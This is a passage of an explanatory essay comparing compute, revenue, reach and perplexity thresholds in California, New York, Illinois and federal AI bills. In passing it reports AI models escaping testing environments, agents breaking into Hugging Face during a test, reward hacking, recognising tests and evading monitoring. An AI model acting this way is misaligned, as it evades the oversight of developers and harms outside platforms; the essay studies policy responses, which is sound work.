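Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He was right that the duties depended on the model rather than its use, but they did not set separate standards for basic functions. They required the developer to take reasonable care against mass casualties and comparable harms, and a model that can answer simple questions may also be able to help with a cyberattack.

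A rule based on use also comes too late for some purposes, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know before training what customers will do with it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, argued in *newsom vetoes sb 1047* that restrictions on use would leave developers free to build unsafe systems, with no way to enforce the restrictions on users, "let alone on the systems themselves".

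The incidents of 2026 favour Mowshowitz's side of this dispute. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A law that applied only to systems in high-risk uses would have missed these cases, because the developers were still testing the models.

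### Adaptability and evidence

Newsom wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", but he did not mention that SB 1047 required an agency to update the compute thresholds every year. That requirement would have been stronger than the update process in SB 53, which he later signed. However, the agency could not have replaced compute with another measure, and its first update might have come more than two years after the veto.

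Newsom's complaint about evidence was fairer. He wanted a policy based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and the bill did not explain why danger began at 10^26 operations or $100 million. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks, but the bill already required developers to consider the Institute's guidance and the state's auditing rules to be consistent with it.

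Wiener replied on social media that, with Congress paralysed, the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported. Waiting for evidence is risky if the harm comes first. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), finds that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

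Newsom has not always held himself to the same standard. The R Street Institute, a think tank, criticises an order he signed about 18 months after the veto. The order directs state agencies to require AI suppliers to attest to their policies on matters such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy", but does not define those terms.

### Too little and too much

JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported that Newsom found the bill both too narrow and too broad. Both complaints can be true, since a compute threshold can miss dangerous models while covering harmless ones.

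No change to SB 1047's threshold could have met both complaints. A lower threshold would have covered more small models but put heavy duties on more companies, and a higher one would have done the reverse. If each system were judged by its actual risk, as Newsom proposed, someone would have to examine models of every size to find the dangerous ones, and small developers would bear part of the cost. SB 1047 had no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold, and Newsom did not ask for one.

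### What the expert group advised

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a policy. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. The group published a draft for comment in March 2025 and the final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, in June.

The report's chapter on scoping, or whom a policy should cover, did not fully support either Newsom's position or SB 1047's definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes the chapter's main conclusion on compute. If lawmakers use compute thresholds "at all", they may work best as an "initial filter", an easy way to find developers that may deserve closer scrutiny. The experts thought no single measure was adequate for every purpose. But among measures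 of a model's cost, they considered compute perhaps the most attractive, because dataset size and spending are hard to compare across developers. This difficulty counts against SB 1047's $100 million test, which relied on each developer's own assessment of its costs.

They pointed to the EU's extra criteria and scientific panel as ways to catch risky models below a compute threshold. They also advised lawmakers to watch how developers divide compute between building models and running them.

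The legal research institute LawAI commented on the March draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). The institute agreed that thresholds were useful but would need updating, and warned that numerical thresholds were particularly likely to become obsolete.

### How SB 53 became narrower

At the start of July 2025, SB 53 covered any developer that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. The Assembly's privacy committee then added a second test, annual revenue above $100 million. It wanted to avoid overburdening start-ups and noted that the AI company Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal. The committee presented the change as a response to the experts' doubts about relying on compute alone.

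This version let the Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation from 2027, using measures other than compute if necessary. This power had a limit relevant to Newsom's worry about small models. If the Attorney General concluded that developers that were poorly funded or well behind the leaders posed a substantial risk of catastrophe, the office could only send the legislature a proposal.

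By September the bill had changed again. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 53* (2025) that month, the author narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said they would oppose it unless it changed. Anthropic supported it.

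| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Money | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for heavier duties only |
| Who changes the scope | Government Operations Agency, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |
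| Independent audits | From 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | 10% of compute cost, 30% for repeats | $10 million | $1 million |

The revenue threshold rose fivefold, but the final law also gave duties to developers below it. Under the July version, a developer with revenue of $50 million would have had no duties, however large its models. The law as signed covers every "frontier developer", which means any company that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model or has begun a training run intended to pass that figure. Each must publish a short report on every new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

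Only "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is no more than 0.2% of such a company's revenue.

A company can easily tell whether it passes the revenue test, and it cannot avoid the test by setting up a subsidiary because the law counts affiliates' revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. A company that spent several billion dollars of investors' money on training but had few customers would have only the lighter duties.

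The law counts compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Lawfare lists this definition among the ambiguities that officials should resolve, because it is unclear how it applies to a company that modifies someone else's open model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. Read literally, though, the law would not make either company a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute. SB 1047 avoided some of this confusion by giving fine-tuning its own threshold.

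### The yearly review

In place of the Attorney General's power, the law requires a report. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether and how to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must take five things into account:

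1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It must align with a federal definition as far as that suits the law's purposes.
2. The views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover them.
4. How complicated it is to decide who is covered, with a preference for simpler tests.
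5. Whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three closely follow the criteria that Bommasani and colleagues used to compare thresholds. Compute and revenue meet all three better than tests of what a model can do. Developers can run such tests only after at least some training, and outsiders find them harder to repeat.

The review may well raise the threshold, because the law requires the department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As in the EU, that calls for a higher threshold as training runs grow. The committee's analysis also mentions better training methods, which are a reason to lower it. Under SB 1047, the agency's goal was to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, which would have justified lowering the threshold as methods improved. SB 53 is therefore less able than the vetoed bill to deal with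 dangerous small models. An early version of SB 53's findings said that such models might need "additional legislation".

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a response to "scope creep", since more developers will train models above 10^26 operations over time. Epoch AI's middle forecast was about 30 such models by the end of 2026. The revenue test limits how many of their developers have the heavier duties, but all have the lighter ones.

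The California Department of Technology collected comments until 1 June 2026 and said it might publish them with their authors' names. It does not appear to have released the comments or a draft of its recommendations. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, listed no report in August 2026. The report is due in less than four weeks.

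A report delivered on time would still change nothing by itself, because California's legislature would have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it. The FCC can raise its broadband benchmark by a vote, yet it left the benchmark unchanged in most of its reports.

### Why Newsom signed SB 53

SB 53 addressed almost none of Newsom's objections to SB 1047's threshold. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of where they are used, and its threshold is harder to update than SB 1047's. The bill's scope also narrowed in the months before he signed it.

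The two bills differ mainly in what happens above the threshold. SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a model, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to explain what they are doing. A crude threshold does less damage when crossing it leads only to disclosure, which is close to the experts' idea of an initial filter. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 on similar grounds.

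The expert report also gave Newsom a reason to change course. When he announced the signing, he said the law built on the report's recommendations and would help the state protect the public while encouraging innovation (Governor of California, 2025). The law also makes companies disclose their risk assessments, which produces some of the evidence he had found lacking. He had acknowledged in 2024 that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

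Politics probably mattered too. The bill's author had given up audits, most of the penalty and the Attorney General's rule-making power to reduce industry opposition. None of this proves what Newsom was thinking, but it suggests that he objected in 2024 more to the duties than to the threshold that triggered them.

### The proposals of November 2026

Newsom has since moved towards the duties he rejected. On 18 September 2026 he ordered officials to convene experts on strengthening the law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), he asked them to consider independent auditors inside AI companies and a shutdown mechanism for frontier models.

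He also wanted the definition of a critical safety incident broadened to include the Hugging Face attack. Under *California SB 53* (2025), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the other categories fit the attack poorly unless the model deceived its developer. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The September 2025 amendments created this gap, and a different compute threshold would not have closed it.

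In recommendations published on 18 November, the experts proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and that state officials might assign auditors to companies. None of this is law, and legislators return on 7 December. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to follow through.

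The recommendations would also use compute in a new way, by letting the state limit how much of it a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research. The limit is meant to slow a process in which each model designs a more powerful successor. Companies would have to disclose how much compute they use for this purpose. The cap would be harder to enforce than SB 53's threshold, because a company runs research, testing and ordinary programming on the same computers and would itself classify the work.

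## Compute and revenue thresholds in New York, Illinois and US federal rules

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a frontier AI bill, in June 2025, while California's was still considering SB 53. RAISE's thresholds, like SB 1047's, combined training compute with training cost. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 uses SB 53's thresholds instead, a change Governor Kathy Hochul obtained without vetoing the bill.

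### The price of a signature in New York

New York's original RAISE Act bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million, which would have partly closed the gap that distillation leaves in compute thresholds. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* adds that the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

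New York governors can veto an ordinary bill but cannot delete parts of it. They often negotiate with legislative leaders after a bill has passed, then sign it in return for a promise to change it. The legislature keeps the promise by passing a second bill, called a chapter amendment, early in the next session. The name comes from the numbering of each new law as a chapter of that year's laws. The promise has no legal force, but legislators who broke it would have trouble getting later bills signed.

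Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, writing in her approval memo that she was doing so "on the basis of this agreement" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In early January, Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) noted that the statute still contained compute-cost thresholds that legislators had promised to replace. Legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the result a substantial overhaul.

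A chapter amendment can give a governor more than a veto can, because it produces a new law on terms the governor helped to write instead of leaving the law as it was. In Maine, Governor Mills vetoed the data centre bill because it did not exempt the project in Jay. Under New York's practice, she could have signed it in return for an exemption the next year, if the legislators who had already rejected one had agreed.

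The amended RAISE Act covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and offers its models in New York. It excludes companies that only build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The heavier duties have an annual revenue threshold of $500 million, as in SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

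The new test covers a different set of companies. A start-up that had spent $300 million on computing for frontier models and earned $20 million would have had every duty under the original bill, but now has only the lighter ones. A rich technology company that the old cost threshold would have excluded could now have the heavier duties. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and the price fell by a quarter each year, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $68 million in 2026, which is below the old threshold.

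The RAISE Act gives rule-making power to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). General power to make rules does not by itself let an agency change a number in a statute, as EPA found when it tried to raise the Clean Air Act's thresholds.

### Illinois and Utah

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes its thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, as materially identical to those in California and New York. Illinois went further than either state on duties by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

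SB 315 has a weak process for updating its rules. From January 2029, a state agency must report every year on safety incidents and recommend changes to the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but only the legislature can make those changes. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow about 21-fold between January 2027, when the law takes effect, and the first report.

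Because the three states use the same numbers, a company can work out once whether it meets the thresholds in all of them. Each state is also less likely to change its numbers, since they would then differ from the others'.

A Utah bill with the same two numbers, HB 286, failed in 2026. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that it was "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The word "unfixable" suggests that different numbers would not have saved the bill.

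### The federal thresholds that lapsed

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold into American rules. The order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected them and what safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. ESM3, the protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, was above that threshold, although it is far below every state's threshold today. The order let the Commerce Department update the thresholds, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

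The department had also used 10^26 in an export framework that it published a week before Biden left office. The framework limited exports of advanced chips and controlled exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted any model less powerful than the best model with public parameters, so its scope would have narrowed automatically as open models improved. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the framework.

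Both federal thresholds ended because a new administration rejected the legal instruments that contained them, not because it objected to the number. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois kept using 10^26 operations.

### The bills in Congress

The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also uses 10^26. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The bill adds two higher tiers based on revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in the middle tier would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those in the top tier would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

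| Law or bill | Model test | Money test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | More than 10^26 FLOP, costing over $100 million | Over $100 million in total compute costs, for all duties |
| RAISE Act as amended, and Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue of $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, middle tier | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months |
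| FRONTIER Act, top tier | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over 36 months |
| Anthropic's proposal | Very large models | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |

The spending test covers some companies that face lighter requirements under the state laws. A developer that earns $100 million a year and spends $2 billion of investors' money on AI would be in the federal middle tier but below the states' revenue threshold. A developer that spent the same but had no revenue would fall outside that tier, because the FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending. Anthropic's proposal would cover that company because it requires only one of the two, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

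Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise them by regulation, but may not lower them. Yet the official must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the official found that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations was dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to models of that size.

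As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

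In November Trahan announced a change to "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not released the new text. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. This is hard to answer because the thresholds make different laws stricter for different companies. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $200 million in annual AI spending has the heavier duties in New York, but its three-year spending of $600 million would put it in the lowest federal tier. For the developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending, the federal law would be stricter.

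The bill has been in committee since July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported the figure in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If the figure excludes reinforcement learning, which the state laws count, some of these models may still exceed the threshold.

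This is the strongest evidence so far that technical progress is letting capable models stay under the American thresholds. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if just one of its models had passed 10^26 operations. But the state laws require a transparency report for each new frontier model, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models may not legally be frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's official could not correct this, because the official cannot lower the threshold.

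### Measuring the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Many of the dangers that concern them come from how a company works, such as how it protects its research secrets and uses models internally before release, rather than from any one model. They suggest a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an example. A company would know its budget before it trained anything, and a small firm would be well below the threshold.

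The financial thresholds in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act only partly address gains in training efficiency, because they apply only to companies that have trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations. A test based only on spending would keep Anthropic covered however efficient its training became, but it would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by modifying a public one.

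Companies could try to get under a spending threshold by splitting up or by classifying AI work as ordinary software development. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together and counts AI spending regardless of how companies classify it in their accounts. But it also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company just under the $1 billion threshold would move closer to it by testing its models more thoroughly.

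A spending threshold would also drift, though probably more slowly than one based on compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year while the price of computing falls by a quarter each year, the cost of those runs grows about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, cost rises tenfold in about 22 months, compared with 18 months for compute. Total research budgets probably grow more slowly than the cost of the largest run, because they also cover staff and smaller experiments.

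### Counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a trigger based on a model's reach, meaning the number of people who interact with it directly. This trigger would complement tests of compute and capability. The study focuses on harms that grow with use, such as bias, which a widely used model can cause even if it is far from the most advanced. The EU AI Act already treats reach as a reason to designate a model as posing systemic risk, and presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users has a high impact on the EU market.

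Reach is hard to count when people use a model through another company's app, because the developer may see only the app's requests. A developer could also spread its users over several near-identical versions, each below the threshold, unless regulators counted their users together. Reach is also zero until release, so a threshold based on reach alone would not have covered the model behind the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which were taking part in a test at that stage.

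A threshold based on user numbers would limit drift, since a model cannot have more users in the EU than the EU has people. The 45-million-user threshold in the Digital Services Act is about a tenth of the population, so no service can exceed it more than about tenfold. The Commission must also adjust that threshold if the population changes by 5% or more. But the number of users is a poor measure of how much a model is used if it works mostly as an agent, since one user may run thousands of copies.

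### Measuring prediction

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a third measure on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare how well their models predict text after pre-training. For a test text of n tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ to the second, and so on:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

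A lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, meaning it gave the right token a typical probability of 37%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

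Companies would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they could monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, adopted the idea on 30 November. They said OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, and they cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). The agreement would be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same measurements to decide which models a law covers.

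Perplexity measures a result, unlike compute, so the score falls if a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same number of operations. The measure would therefore avoid much of the drift that has let Claude models stay below 10^26 operations. Developers can also forecast the score from smaller runs, which would give them some warning before a large run.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not reflect anything that happens after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar log-perplexity scores, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of performance on many tests, because o3 had far more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 on log-perplexity and 137 on the index. A rule that stopped models with log-perplexity below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable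 o3.

Pachocki acknowledged this weakness and three others, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Scores from different companies are hard to compare, perplexity does not correspond to any useful task, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that minimum, a small improvement could mean a large gain in ability, so lowering a perplexity limit in equal steps would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

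Scores are hard to compare partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model scores 0.8 per token with tokens that average four bytes, and another scores 0.9 with tokens that average five. Lower is better, so the second has the worse score per token but predicts better per byte (0.18 against 0.20). Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's only because it used the same test set and the same tokens. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggesting that companies report bits per byte instead.

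A company facing a limit on perplexity would want its model to look worse at prediction. It could exclude the kinds of text in the test set from its training data, or do less pre-training and more reinforcement learning. Kaplan fears the second option, because badly designed reinforcement learning can teach models to chase rewards in unintended ways. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pre-training misbehaved less. Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes this result harder to interpret.

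Perplexity would have been a poor guide to progress from 2023 to 2025. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart, pre-training scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. Scores then improved sharply in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the chart's shape is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

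Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, independent auditors working inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Most of these need a finished model or an expert's judgement, so a developer could not use them to find out before training whether a law would apply.
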